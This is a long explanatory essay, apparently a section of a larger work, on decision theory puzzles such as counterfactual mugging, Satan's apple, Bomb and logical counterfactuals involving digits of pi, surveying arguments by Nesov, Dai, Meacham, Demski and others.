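Yudkowsky argued for paying on the grounds of reflective consistency. He argued that an updateful agent that expected such offers would rewrite itself to pay, and that a way of deciding is faulty if thinking ahead is enough to make an agent abandon it.

For the agent to benefit from rewriting itself to pay, it has to expect such offers often enough, and not expect too many others that reward refusers instead. It also has to believe that the rewrite would affect what Omega predicts. A causal agent won't believe this if Omega copied its program beforehand and bases the prediction on the copy.

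Barnett discusses a case from Soares and Fallenstein that shows how much the timing matters. A researcher has a copy of an AI agent's original source code. He can release a virus that does $150 of damage to the agent unless it pays him $100, but he will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he obtains the code, the agent has a chance to modify itself so that it always refuses to pay.

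A standard causal agent treats the researcher's decision as settled. If the probability of the virus is p, modifying itself to refuse payment has an expected cost of $150 × p, because it would suffer the damage. Staying as it is has an expected cost of $100 × p, because it would pay. It therefore doesn't modify itself, although the researcher would have left it alone if he had expected it to refuse.

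By the same reasoning, a causal agent that thinks ahead about Omega would make itself pay only where Omega's information comes from after the change. That is less than a full conversion to updateless decision theory. An evidential agent would go further, since rewriting itself is evidence that Omega predicted payment even if the prediction is already made. But once either agent has heard "tails", neither has any wish to become a payer for this particular toss. (A mathematical fact complicates the matter, because an agent can write a successor program before doing the calculation.)

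Another question is whether a good decision rule has to recommend itself. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem, so we can apply a decision rule to it. Building on this, Meacham calls a rule self-recommending, given a set of beliefs and desires, if the strategies its followers act on are among those the rule rates best.

We shouldn't expect a decision rule to recommend itself in every case. Suppose someone knows that a coin landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would rather be someone who always bets on heads than rely on a decision rule applied to the poorer information she will have later. An agent who expects her values to change may have a similar reason to distrust her later choices. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update by Bayes' rule, keep their values and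 follow the rule they have adopted.

Counterfactual mugging can arise for agents who meet all these conditions. When Omega asks for the money, the agent has forgotten nothing and wants the same things as before. Its earlier wish to be a payer is harder to dismiss because the only change since then is that it has learned something true.

### Binding and resolute choice

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004) gives the best-known defence of standard decision theory against this kind of problem. In one of its puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a finite time. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, which is a loss of 10 for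 her.

Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece won't affect what she does about the others. Each piece is then worth taking, because it gives her more apple, and whether she loses Eden depends only on whether she takes infinitely many of the others. So she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing them all would have left her with 0.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't think Eve has reasoned badly. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. No adviser can influence the others, so each is right to recommend taking his piece, and the result is a disaster that none of them could have prevented. Eve has no way to bind herself, for instance to taking only the first million pieces, but they consider this a practical handicap rather than a form of irrationality.

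Meacham turns this defence into a general principle, which he calls the Binding Principle. If a theory has a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. The principle would protect someone who refuses to pay Omega, because she could have bound herself to pay if she had known about the game, and only Nesov's conditions prevented her from doing so.

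Meacham rejects the principle because giving an agent the option of binding herself changes the decision problem. He compares it to a case where Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. If the man could choose by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, he would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving. But that doesn't help a man without such a coin, and it doesn't excuse a theory that gives him bad advice. Likewise, someone whom Omega asks for $100 would have been fine if she could have bound herself, but that is irrelevant because she couldn't.

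Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a bad result isn't the fault of any particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. But his cohesive theory avoids these results by telling agents to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. He admits that the theory has odd consequences. For example, it implies that an alcoholic should go to her favourite bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects to give in once she is there.

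Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) continue the debate over Satan's apple in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. They point out that people in Eve's position are open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them poorer, although their preferences have no obvious defect. They examine binding as one of several possible solutions. Counterfactual mugging involves only one coin and one request, so its difficulty can't be blamed on infinity, as the trouble in these other puzzles might be.

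Other philosophers have argued that an agent can stick to a plan without any outside device. Meacham mentions Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, whose account of "resolute choice" has the agent carry out an earlier plan even when a new calculation would favour something else. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that such plans could bind an agent because her past decision has rational authority over what she does later. She is still in rational control when she acts on the decision, rather than being controlled by it as if by a mechanism.

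Meacham notes that theories of resolute choice would require Eve to stop after some number of pieces if she had planned to. Nesov's agent had made no plan, so resolute choice supports paying only if it also covers plans the agent would have made but never did. That extension makes it look much more like Meacham's theory.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Both arguments so far ask the agent to give weight to an earlier point of view. Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it independently devised a symmetric case that is meant to show that agents who refuse to pay lose by their own standards. Leong describes it in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

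| Policy | Coin falls heads | Coin falls tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma between you and the person you would have been if the coin had fallen the other way. Refusing saves you $100, whatever that person would have done. But the same reason to refuse applies on both heads and tails, so if you act on it, you end up with nothing however the coin lands. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way.

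This argument avoids the charge of circularity because it doesn't average over a branch the agent knows to be unreal. The payer is $9,900 better off in the branch that actually occurs. The argument is that agents that never count the unreal branch lose out however the coin falls, so ignoring that branch can't be the right general rule. If so, the refuser needs some other reason not to pay in Nesov's version.

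One objection is that an agent can pay in the symmetric case without caring about the other branch. If it knows that it would act the same way on heads as on tails, it can infer from paying now that Omega predicted it would pay if the coin had landed the other way. It gives up $100 and expects to receive $10,000 in the real world, much as an evidential agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

A suggested fix is to raise the price on tails to $200. The two requests are then no longer symmetric, and someone who would pay $100 on heads might refuse to pay $200 on tails without being inconsistent. An agent that always pays still gets $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, while one that never pays gets nothing.

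The fix weakens the link between the two choices but probably doesn't break it. Anyone willing to pay $200 on tails would very likely pay $100 on heads. In the other direction, even a slight link can be enough for an evidential agent. When asked for $100 on heads, it does better to pay if paying raises its probability that it would pay on tails by more than one percentage point, since 1 per cent of $10,000 is $100. It can therefore pay in the symmetric case and still refuse in Nesov's, where knowing on tails that Omega predicted payment brings it no money.

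A causal agent can't escape this way. It regards Omega's prediction as settled and refuses on both sides, whether or not the prices match. But one commenter on Leong's post pointed out that causal theorists already know they do badly against predictors, and it isn't clear why another example should change their minds.

One can also accept the lesson of the symmetric case and still refuse to pay in the original one. In the symmetric case, the person on each side of the coin benefits from the other's willingness to pay, but in Nesov's version the person on tails pays and gets nothing back. Some defenders of paying think it unprincipled to count the other branch only when the two sides can help each other. That seems too harsh, since people often distinguish mutual help from one-sided sacrifice. The symmetric case does show that a causal agent loses money in its own branch if it ignores the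 other.

In Leong's refined version, Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done if the coin had fallen the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you the result of the toss, explains the rules and asks for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope. If Omega predicted that you would have refused, it does $1 million of damage to you.

One commenter would still refuse, arguing that the other version of him doesn't exist and so can't get him punished. But the sealed prediction is real and in front of him. Another commenter replied that Omega would correctly predict his refusal and do the damage, so he must be wrong to expect to escape unharmed. The first commenter then wondered whether he had understood the rules.

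Another objection is that Leong has replaced a bribe with extortion. Some people who would accept Omega's original offer think you should not give in to threats, because paying encourages more of them. Leong responds by stipulating that no one will ever find out, that refusing won't discourage Omega, and that Omega will never do anything like this again.

### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

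Some philosophers accept that it is good to be a payer but deny that it is rational to pay. Parfit held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even though acting on it will be irrational. On this view, if you hear about Omega before the toss, you should make yourself a payer, perhaps with a pill or a contract, but you are still making a mistake when you later hand over the $100. Gauthier and McClennen disagree. They hold that adopting a rational plan can make it rational to do what the plan requires.

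Refusers can use Parfit's distinction to answer the reflective-consistency argument. They can agree that an agent would want to rewrite itself but deny that this has any bearing on what it is rational to do after the toss. Causal theorists have long argued something similar about Newcomb's problem. As Meacham recounts, Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that if a good predictor rewards irrational people, they will get rich, but their wealth is no evidence that they chose well.

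Schwarz makes the point with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon gives the million to people disposed to take both boxes. He thinks this case looks completely analogous to Newcomb's problem. If the demon can reward either disposition, getting the reward in one case doesn't by itself show that the disposition is rational.

Recent critics of functional decision theory have taken the distinction further. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* insists that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, and that which dispositions are desirable and how to program an AI are separate questions. A commenter objected that this tried to win the argument by definition. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of a long exchange between two bloggers, says their core disagreement is about whether what it is rational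 to do can differ from what kind of agent it is rational to be.

MacAskill's Bomb case shows why the distinction is appealing. You have to choose between two transparent boxes, Left and Right. Right costs $100 and is otherwise harmless. Left is free, but you can see a live bomb in it. A predictor put the bomb there if and only if it predicted you would choose Right. It makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, and you know you will never meet another agent or face another prediction.

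Judged by the odds before you see the bomb, it is better to be someone who takes Left. That person has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of finding a bomb there and dying, while someone who takes Right always loses $100, so taking Left has the higher expected value unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. Under functional decision theory, you should therefore take Left even when you can see the bomb.

*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* uses the same case and proposes treating theories like this one as accounts of what to commit to. Committing to Left before you see the boxes may be a good bet, but it is much harder to believe that someone who has made no commitment should knowingly blow themselves up.

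Bomb has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, but the person who follows the policy loses their life instead of $100. Someone who finds Bomb decisive has to explain why updating is right there and wrong with Omega. The size of the loss can't explain the difference, because the expected-value calculation already accounts for it. Defenders of functional decision theory can reply that Bomb only seems absurd because a predictor's mistake is too improbable for us to take seriously, but by stipulation, you are in that improbable situation.

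Barnett uses Parfit's own hitchhiker case to defend the opposite view. Standard causal and evidential agents can't convincingly promise to pay the driver, but an agent that ignores the fact that it is home can make the promise and keep it. Barnett argues that promising and then paying makes the agent's life go best, and that a good theory should allow this without requiring an extra power to bind oneself. Parfit's distinction would still count the payment as a mistake, though an odd one, since only people disposed to make it get out of the desert.

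### Caring about a branch known to be unreal

Unlike the hitchhiker, who is alive to pay whatever he owes, the person on tails has received nothing. Nesov himself asked in *Counterfactual Mugging* whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit could count as winning. Barnett calls this the biggest problem for a policy-based theory. The agent uses what it has learned when it applies its policy, but it also lets events it knows never happened affect what it does.

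Barnett would pay anyway, but admits seeing "no compelling argument" for it in this specific case. The support comes from the hitchhiker case, where the same refusal to condition on an observation saves the agent's life. This support is fairly weak, since someone could accept a rule of paying for benefits they have already received by being a payer. That rule would require paying the driver but not Omega.

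Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author, thinks the mistake is more basic and lies in the idea of maximising expected utility. Leong quotes him as saying that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once an observation rules them out. Garrabrant thinks people should have abandoned that assumption when they discovered updatelessness. For a refuser, though, the assumption may just describe what she values. She wants things to go well in the world she is in, and until she hears the result, that could be a world where the coin fell heads. Once she knows it fell tails, she can regret that she never had the chance to commit to paying beforehand and still think that paying the $100 now would achieve nothing she cares about.

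## Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

In the original problem, the coin could have landed heads, and Omega would then have rewarded people who would have paid on tails. In September 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin with a digit of pi, which makes the alternative outcome impossible. Omega says it has just found out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and because 8 is even, it asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid when the digit was even.

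The digit is 8, counting from after the decimal point. The wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* adds that you don't know this offhand. If you give each parity a probability of one half, the expected value of paying is $4,950, the same as for the coin. As with the coin, Omega's decision to run the game doesn't depend on the result.

Nesov thought the two problems were essentially the same. He hoped the new one would destroy the intuition that a coin could land either way but a logical truth couldn't. He was less sure what a human should do in either case. He had changed his mind a couple of times and, for the time being, trusted the theory that recommends paying.

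### Collecting the reward without ever paying

When the coin lands heads, Omega clearly has to work out how you would respond to hearing "tails". Now suppose Omega uses the 10,001st digit of pi, which is 5, instead of the coin. It owes you $10,000 if you would have paid had this digit been even. But the digit is odd, so however well Omega predicts your response to it, Omega learns only what you do when the digit is odd.

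Dai had already noticed that an agent could exploit this, in an exchange that prompted Nesov's post. He imagined an agent that can't compute the digit yet but will be able to when Omega arrives. The agent should plan to compute it then and pay only if it is the kind of digit that Omega rewards, which in Nesov's version is odd. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100, and the agent does the calculation and refuses. If it is odd, Omega predicts that the agent will compute an odd digit and pay, so Omega gives it $10,000. Dai couldn't see why the agent shouldn't win both ways.

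This stemmed from a disagreement about how far updatelessness goes. Dai thought that an updateless agent ignores what Omega tells it about the digit but can still rule out a possibility by its own calculation. Nesov thought it shouldn't update on its own calculations either, because an agent sometimes has to plan for situations that turn out to be impossible.

Dai's plan works if Omega predicts what the agent does with the true digit, which is odd. But the offer depends on what the agent would do if the digit were even, so Nesov needed to explain how Omega could predict that.

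### Editing the program

Suppose the agent's program contains a procedure, Pi(n), that computes the nth digit of pi. Dai's plan then takes one line:

if Is_Odd(Pi(n)) then give $100

For n = 10,001, Pi(n) returns 5, so the test is true and the program gives $100. In Nesov's post, Omega replaces the whole test, Is_Odd(Pi(n)), with the value "false" before running the program. The line then reads "if false then give $100", so the program gives nothing and the agent gets no reward.

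Nesov calls this replacement "surgery" and thinks we do the same thing when we imagine a coin landing differently. We take an agent that knows the coin landed heads, replace that knowledge with "tails", and see what it does. But the agent receives the result of the toss as a single input, whereas it has to work out the parity of the digit.

How Omega predicts makes a large difference to which program does best. These are the average payoffs if each parity has a probability of one half:

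| Program | Omega runs it unedited | Omega edits the digit test |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever the digit is | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the digit is even | −$50 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the digit is odd | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Without the edit, Dai's plan earns $50 more than always paying, because it collects the same reward and never hands over $100. An agent that computes the digit and pays exactly when Omega asks does worst. When the digit is odd, Omega watches it compute an odd digit and refuse, so it never gets a reward. With the edit, that agent does as well as one that always pays, and Dai's plan earns nothing.

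The edit also avoids the problem with contradictions that Bloom and Demski describe, in which a false mathematical statement lets an agent prove anything. A commenter asked what Omega would do with an agent whose program said to pay if a contradiction is provable. Nesov answered that his edit doesn't introduce a contradiction. Omega writes 7 where the program calls the procedure for the 10,000th digit, rather than making the procedure itself return 7. The result is an ordinary program, slightly different from the original.

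Dai replied that the problem might then be about the agent's uncertainty over its own source code rather than about mathematics. Suppose the agent's digit test returns "even". Either the digit is even, or it is odd and this is a copy whose test Omega has edited. The agent can't tell which, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit, and pay. Dai hadn't worked out the details, and his original updateless theory assumed that an agent knows its own code. But the argument closely resembles the one for an agent that might be a simulation, and an agent that accepts it can still believe that a logical truth couldn't have been otherwise. If Omega really does run edited copies, the digit of pi weakens that intuition much less than Nesov hoped.

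### What you would do if 1 were even

Dai also asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced the digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, the smallest non-negative integer, or 0. If he wouldn't, what is special about pi, given that the agent can compute the digit? If he would, how does anyone work out what would happen if 0 were odd?

Dai concluded that an agent's source code doesn't determine what the agent would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were even. Omega can compute an answer, but it will be more or less arbitrary and depend on the details of Omega's own program.

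Nesov thought the coin, the digit and the evenness of 1 differed only in degree. The coin is the easiest case because the agent learns the result by observation, so we can point to where the information comes in. The digit is one step harder, but very little else the agent knows depends on it, so we can still trace its influence back to the procedure that computes it. The evenness of 1 affects almost everything the agent knows about numbers, so an edit would be difficult and not at all obvious. Nesov still trusted that the same idea would extend to it.

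Another comment tests this with an arithmetic question: what is 13 × 3 if 3 × 3 is 8? Someone who multiplies in the usual decimal way writes 8 for 3 × 3, then 3 for 1 × 3, and gets 38. Someone who multiplies in binary adds shifted copies of a number and never looks up 3 × 3, so the supposition doesn't affect the answer, which is still 39. Nesov replied by asking which 3 × 3 was meant. In his view, the supposition makes sense only if it refers to a specific part of a particular system. That reply seems to concede much of Dai's point, because two people who know the same arithmetic can then give different answers.

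A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a false mathematical statement were true. Updateless decision theory needs such claims even in problems that don't involve pi. The agent is a fixed program, so its choice of policy is a mathematical fact, and considering any policy it doesn't choose means supposing something false. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks which laws of logic such a supposition breaks, and how breaking them affects other statements. Soares and Fallenstein weren't sure that these questions are meaningful.

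Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful, and call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They admit that they have no satisfying account of how to do this kind of reasoning. The comparison also helps less with Omega, which already knows that the digit is 5, because a mathematician who has just proved the conjecture has little use for supposing it false.

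There may be no correct procedure to find. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski compares the problem to the invention of probability theory. Anyone who had insisted on first finding the objectively correct beliefs for every situation would have got stuck. Probability theory instead leaves beliefs largely up to the person and imposes a few rules of coherence, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Demski thinks we should look for similar rules for counterfactuals and otherwise allow a wide range of them. He says none of the proposals he considers there deals with counterfactual mugging.

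The mugging would be awkward for such a view because an agent can use its own counterfactuals to choose what to do, but whether it gets $10,000 depends on Omega's. If many different counterfactuals are acceptable, the condition "provided you would have paid" doesn't determine who gets the money until someone specifies which ones Omega uses.

Dai argued that if you knew Omega's program and the reward were large enough, you would rewrite your own code so that Omega came up with the convenient answer. Dai concluded that no decision theory is reflectively consistent, if that requires that an agent following the theory would not want to rewrite itself even in problems like this. This would weaken Yudkowsky's argument for paying, which relies on reflective consistency.

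In the comments under *Two types of updatelessness*, Demski suggests a narrower definition of reflective inconsistency, under which an agent is inconsistent only if it regrets decisions that result from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation. If Omega threatened everything you hold dear unless you turned yourself into some other agent, you would probably do it, but that wouldn't show that you had been reasoning badly. On Demski's test, Omega may fairly copy you and show the copy evidence that you expect you might see, but it may not give the copy an entirely different prior. Showing the copy a false digit of pi seems fair while you can't compute the digit, since for all you know you might learn that it is even. It no longer seems fair once you can compute the digit, because normal operation then never leads you to the false answer.

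### Digit tests that the edit misses

Nesov's edit also requires Omega to find the digit test in the agent's program. Nesov noted that this could be difficult, because the program might be obscure machine code in which no single expression corresponds to Is_Odd(Pi(n)). He answered that when you talk about what you would do if the digit were even, you are referring to that test, or to something from which your mind builds it. This may explain which part of the program Omega ought to change, but not how Omega could find it.

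A program could also work out the digit twice, once with Pi(n) and once in a calculation that seems to have nothing to do with pi. If Omega edits only Pi(n), the two results disagree and the program can tell that it is in Omega's test. One commenter on LessWrong suggested a more thorough check, in which the agent gives the digit it has apparently found to a separate theorem prover and has the prover connect it with as many other mathematical facts as possible. The agent pays if the prover finds a contradiction and refuses otherwise.

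When the digit is odd, Omega edits the program to make the digit seem even. The prover finds the contradiction, so the agent pays and Omega rewards it with $10,000. When the digit is even, the prover finds no contradiction and the agent keeps its $100. The agent again gets the better outcome in both cases, even though this Omega was designed to prevent that.

Omega could respond by editing the theorem prover as well, but then it would also have to edit whatever the prover relies on, and so on, with no obvious stopping point. Some agents may have no digit test to edit. In *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, Garrabrant considers an agent that reasons with a very general method for predicting strings of bits, which favours strings with short descriptions. A string of pi's digits has a short description, while a string that follows pi for a long time and then departs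 from it needs a longer one. A powerful predictor of this kind that has seen enough of pi will therefore expect the true digit, even if nobody has taught it any mathematics. Its knowledge of the digit is hard to isolate because it is part of the agent's general method of prediction.

A different problem arises if the agent checks the digit. A user called jacobt described it in a comment on Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), where the stakes are $1,000 and $1,000,000. Suppose the millionth digit is odd, and Omega wants to know whether you would have paid if it had been even and you had checked. But if you had checked, you would have found that it was odd. Omega could ask what you would do if your check had gone wrong, but then you have to doubt your own mental faculties, and the question is no longer about pi. If you don't check, the problem is well defined,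 because Omega can lie to you about the digit.

The reply to jacobt conceded that the problem requires imagining something impossible whether the digit is even or odd. If the digit is even, the agent has to imagine an odd one to see what its payment could have earned. If the digit is odd, Omega has to imagine an even one to decide whether to pay. Stating the problem therefore looks about as hard as solving it.

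Alex Appel argued that the edit makes the problem unfair. Suppose two agents both follow Dai's plan of paying only if the digit is odd. One finds the digit by calling Pi(n), which Omega knows how to edit. The other uses a roundabout calculation that the edit doesn't affect. Without the edit, the two agents would give the same answer for every digit.

Suppose the digit is odd. Omega edits the first agent's test so that the digit seems to be even, and the agent refuses to pay and gets nothing. Omega tries the same thing with the second agent, but that agent's roundabout calculation still returns an odd digit, so it pays in Omega's test and receives $10,000. Neither agent would actually hand over $100. Appel concluded that Omega rewards how an agent thinks, not what it does, and that missing such a reward doesn't count against a decision theory.

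This problem doesn't arise with the coin, because Omega just gives the agent the input "tails" and looks at the output. Two programs that respond to "tails" in the same way get the same reward, however differently they work inside. A defender of the edit could say that a better Omega would find the second agent's calculation too. But to say which calculations Omega should change, we would already need to know what depends on the digit, which is what a theory of logical counterfactuals was supposed to explain.

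### Choosing the question at random

Nesov's post gives another way to think about the problem that avoids the impossible supposition. It treats the position of the digit as random. Omega asked about the 10,001st digit, which is odd, but it could have asked about the 10,000th, which is even. To find out what you would have done with an even digit, Omega changes 10,001 to 10,000 and runs your program on that, so the test Is_Odd(Pi(10,000)) comes out false without any interference.

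This deals with hidden and duplicated tests. Omega leaves the program alone and gives it a different number, so every calculation of the digit gives the correct result for that number, and a theorem prover finds nothing amiss. Dai's plan stops working too, since an agent that pays only on odd digits will refuse when Omega tries an even one. (Omega still needs some rule for choosing the substitute, because an agent might pay for the 10,000th digit and refuse for some other even one.)

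The drawback is that the agent is now uncertain about which number Omega drew as well as about mathematics, and the draw could easily have been different. The random position serves as the coin, and the digits of pi only translate the draw into "pay" or "ask".

A comment in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* keeps the digit fixed but brings back the coin, which Omega tosses to decide whether to look for an odd digit or an even one. The commenter did this because they thought Omega's purposes matter more with a digit than with a coin. An Omega that picks a digit may already have computed it, while a fair toss breaks any link between what Omega wants and how the game turns out.

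The agent may not need a true coin. In the same thread, someone imagined an Omega that gives the reward if the 10¹⁰th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5. It chose those numbers because people have ten fingers and because of the alphabet positions of certain letters in "reward" and "punish". The reply was that if Omega really chose them for this silly reason, and the agent could verify it, the agent should act as though the reward had a probability of 0.3. With Nesov's stakes, paying would then be worth 0.3 × $10,000 − 0.7 × $100 = $2,930. The respondent would say the same about the tenth digit of pi, which anyone can look up.

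How Omega picks its question matters most when the fact is trivial. A commenter on *Two types of updatelessness* imagines Omega saying that it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only if you would have given it $1 otherwise. The second prime is 3. The commenter first thought the agent should decide based on how Omega chose the statement. He later accepted that you probably shouldn't pay, unless Omega drastically edits the mind of the copy it uses to predict you. He also described an Omega that searches for complicated false statements, which you should refuse to pay even if you can't tell that the statements are false.

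Demski agreed that how Omega picks the sentence matters, but thought it could sometimes be a reason to pay. If Omega's method is as likely to produce a true sentence as a false one, an agent might pay even when the sentence is an obvious contradiction. Paying would be part of a policy that earns a lot on average over all the sentences Omega might have picked.

### Telling the agent the digit

Dai suggested a smaller change. Omega could ask what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was even. The question has an objective answer even if the digit is odd, because Omega can run your program on the message "the digit is even" and see whether it pays. Giving a program a false message doesn't contradict arithmetic. Omega handles the coin in the same way, and this restores the fairness that Appel found missing, since programs that respond to the message in the same way get the same reward.

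This version works as long as the agent can't compute the digit, but an agent that can compute it can exploit this version too. When told "the digit is even", the agent calculates the digit. If it is odd, the message is false. Omega never lies to the real agent, so this agent must be inside Omega's prediction, and it pays, which earns the real agent $10,000. If the digit is even, the request is real and the agent refuses. Under the prior, this plan has an expected value of $5,000, the same as Dai's original plan.

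The agent can't work out how a coin landed by thinking harder, as it could with a digit of pi. For the digit to behave like a coin here, the agent must not be able to learn it until after deciding.

### Preferring the shorter proof

In the discussion of jacobt's objection, a commenter proposed that Omega decide by comparing proof lengths, which requires neither editing nor randomness. Suppose the millionth digit is odd, and Omega compares two statements, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement whose first half is false counts as true, so both statements are true and Omega can prove both. Omega then goes by the one with the shorter proof. The commenter said that programmers of agents that reason about their own actions were already using the same rule.

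If the agent's program says to pay when the digit is even, Omega can prove the first statement very briefly by reading it off the program. To prove the second, Omega has to compute the digit, show that it is odd, and use the contradiction with "the digit is even" to derive that the agent doesn't pay. The first proof is much shorter, so Omega concludes that the agent would have paid. The rule also stops Dai's plan in its simple form, because if the program says to pay only when the digit is odd, Omega can read off that the agent doesn't pay when it is even.

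One reply pointed out that Omega is comparing the length of the proof that the agent pays with the length of the proof that the digit is odd. If the proof about the digit is very short, the agent may be unable to make the proof that it pays even shorter. An agent willing to pay would then lose the reward because of a fact about pi, and it is hard to see why it should.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* answered that a mathematical fact may only work as a coin if it is harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. If Omega used a fact as simple as 1 = 1, even a causal agent would have worked it out in advance and never committed itself to paying, so it isn't clear that an updateless agent should pay either.

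The length of a proof also depends on the starting axioms. If an agent adds a theorem to its axioms, it no longer needs any steps to prove it. As another comment pointed out, agents in different situations would then disagree about what depends on what. The rule replaces Omega's arbitrary choice of edit with a choice of axioms, which is an improvement but doesn't make the answer objective.

A commenter under *Two types of updatelessness* later built a model along these lines. The agent searches only short proofs, while Omega searches proofs of medium length, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. Proving the digit's parity takes a longer proof than either of them searches. If the digit is even, paying costs the agent $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000 when it finds a medium-length proof that the agent would pay if the digit were even. For each act, the agent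 looks for a short proof of how much it would get with each parity. It adds the two amounts and chooses the act with the larger total.

The agent can easily prove that paying gives a total of $10,000 − $100 = $9,900. To prefer refusing, it would have to prove that Omega rewards it even if it refuses. That would require a medium-length proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays". But if the agent refuses, Omega can prove that it refuses by simulating it. Together, these two proofs would form a medium-length proof that the digit isn't even, which contradicts the assumption that any such proof is long. So the agent never finds a better argument for refusing, and it pays.

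The commenter then found what he called a huge problem with his own model. The agent doesn't know, as we do, that the digit is hard to compute, so as far as it can tell, there might be a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. Omega could then prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays" about anyone, so it would reward refusers too. To rule this out, the agent would have to do something at least as hard as proving that medium-length proofs never lead to a contradiction, which it can't do with short proofs. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

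Demski thought an agent that reasons with probabilities might avoid this. It could use experience, or cryptographers' assumptions about which calculations are infeasible, to guess that a digit is hard to compute. The commenter conceded that he might be right.

### An Omega that doesn't know the digit

All these repairs start from an Omega that knows the digit and has to suppose that it is different. A variant of the card game avoids this. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, Alice keeps a low card hidden so that hiding a high one won't give her away. Demski has since suggested dealing the card with a pseudorandom generator, a fixed calculation whose results look random to anyone who can't carry it out. Whether the card is high or low is then a mathematical fact, but neither player can work it out in advance. Bob doesn't know the result, so he only has to understand how Alice plays and never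 has to imagine that the calculation came out differently.

A comment on Appel's post applies the same idea to counterfactual mugging itself. At an early time, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about the parity of a certain digit of pi. Later, everybody has enough to compute it. The game goes as follows:

- At the early time, Omega works out the probability that the agent will later pay $1, given that the digit is odd. It fixes this number, p.
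- Later, if the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p.
- If the digit is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1.

In this version, an odd digit leads to the request and an even digit leads to the reward. Omega doesn't edit the agent or lie to it. When Omega considers what the agent would do if the digit is odd, it still thinks the digit may well be odd, so it uses an ordinary conditional probability and never has to suppose something it knows to be false.

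If Omega understands the agent well, an agent that will pay makes p close to 1, and an agent that will refuse makes it close to 0. By the prior that they share, paying is worth

0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50

and refusing is worth nothing. If Omega is less certain about the agent, paying is still the better policy so long as it raises p by more than 0.1.

The earlier tricks don't work here. An agent that plans to compute the digit and pay only if it is even will refuse when it is odd. Omega can foresee this, so it sets p to 0. A hidden calculation doesn't help either, because every correct way of computing the digit gives the same result. Appel's two agents would therefore get the same p, unless one of their programs is so obscure that Omega can't tell what it does. In that case Omega has made a mistake about the agent that it could also make with a coin.

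Omega could have an ordinary motive for playing this game. The comment notes that Omega could be a causal agent whose own payoff is highest when p equals its honest estimate, much like Bob when he names a probability for Alice's card. The game does require a digit that nobody can learn anything about early on. This is a strong assumption, though less demanding than assuming that Omega knows how to edit mathematics out of someone's mind.

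By the time Omega asks for the $1, the agent has enough computing power to check the digit itself. It can then see that the digit is odd, that Omega fixed p long ago, and that the $10 depended on the digit being even, which was never possible.

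## Whether to keep paying once the digit is known

As in Nesov's version, Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd, pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on an even one. Suppose that Omega fixes its prediction before anyone can compute the digit, or has some other fair way of working out what the agent would do, so that the agent can't win the reward with a hidden calculation. The agent still has to decide whether to hand over the $100 once it has computed that the digit is even and seen that the reward was never possible.

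### When the agent can do the calculation

An agent that can't compute the digit before it has to answer is in much the same position as with the coin. It has only Omega's word that the digit is even, so an updateful agent refuses and an updateless one pays.

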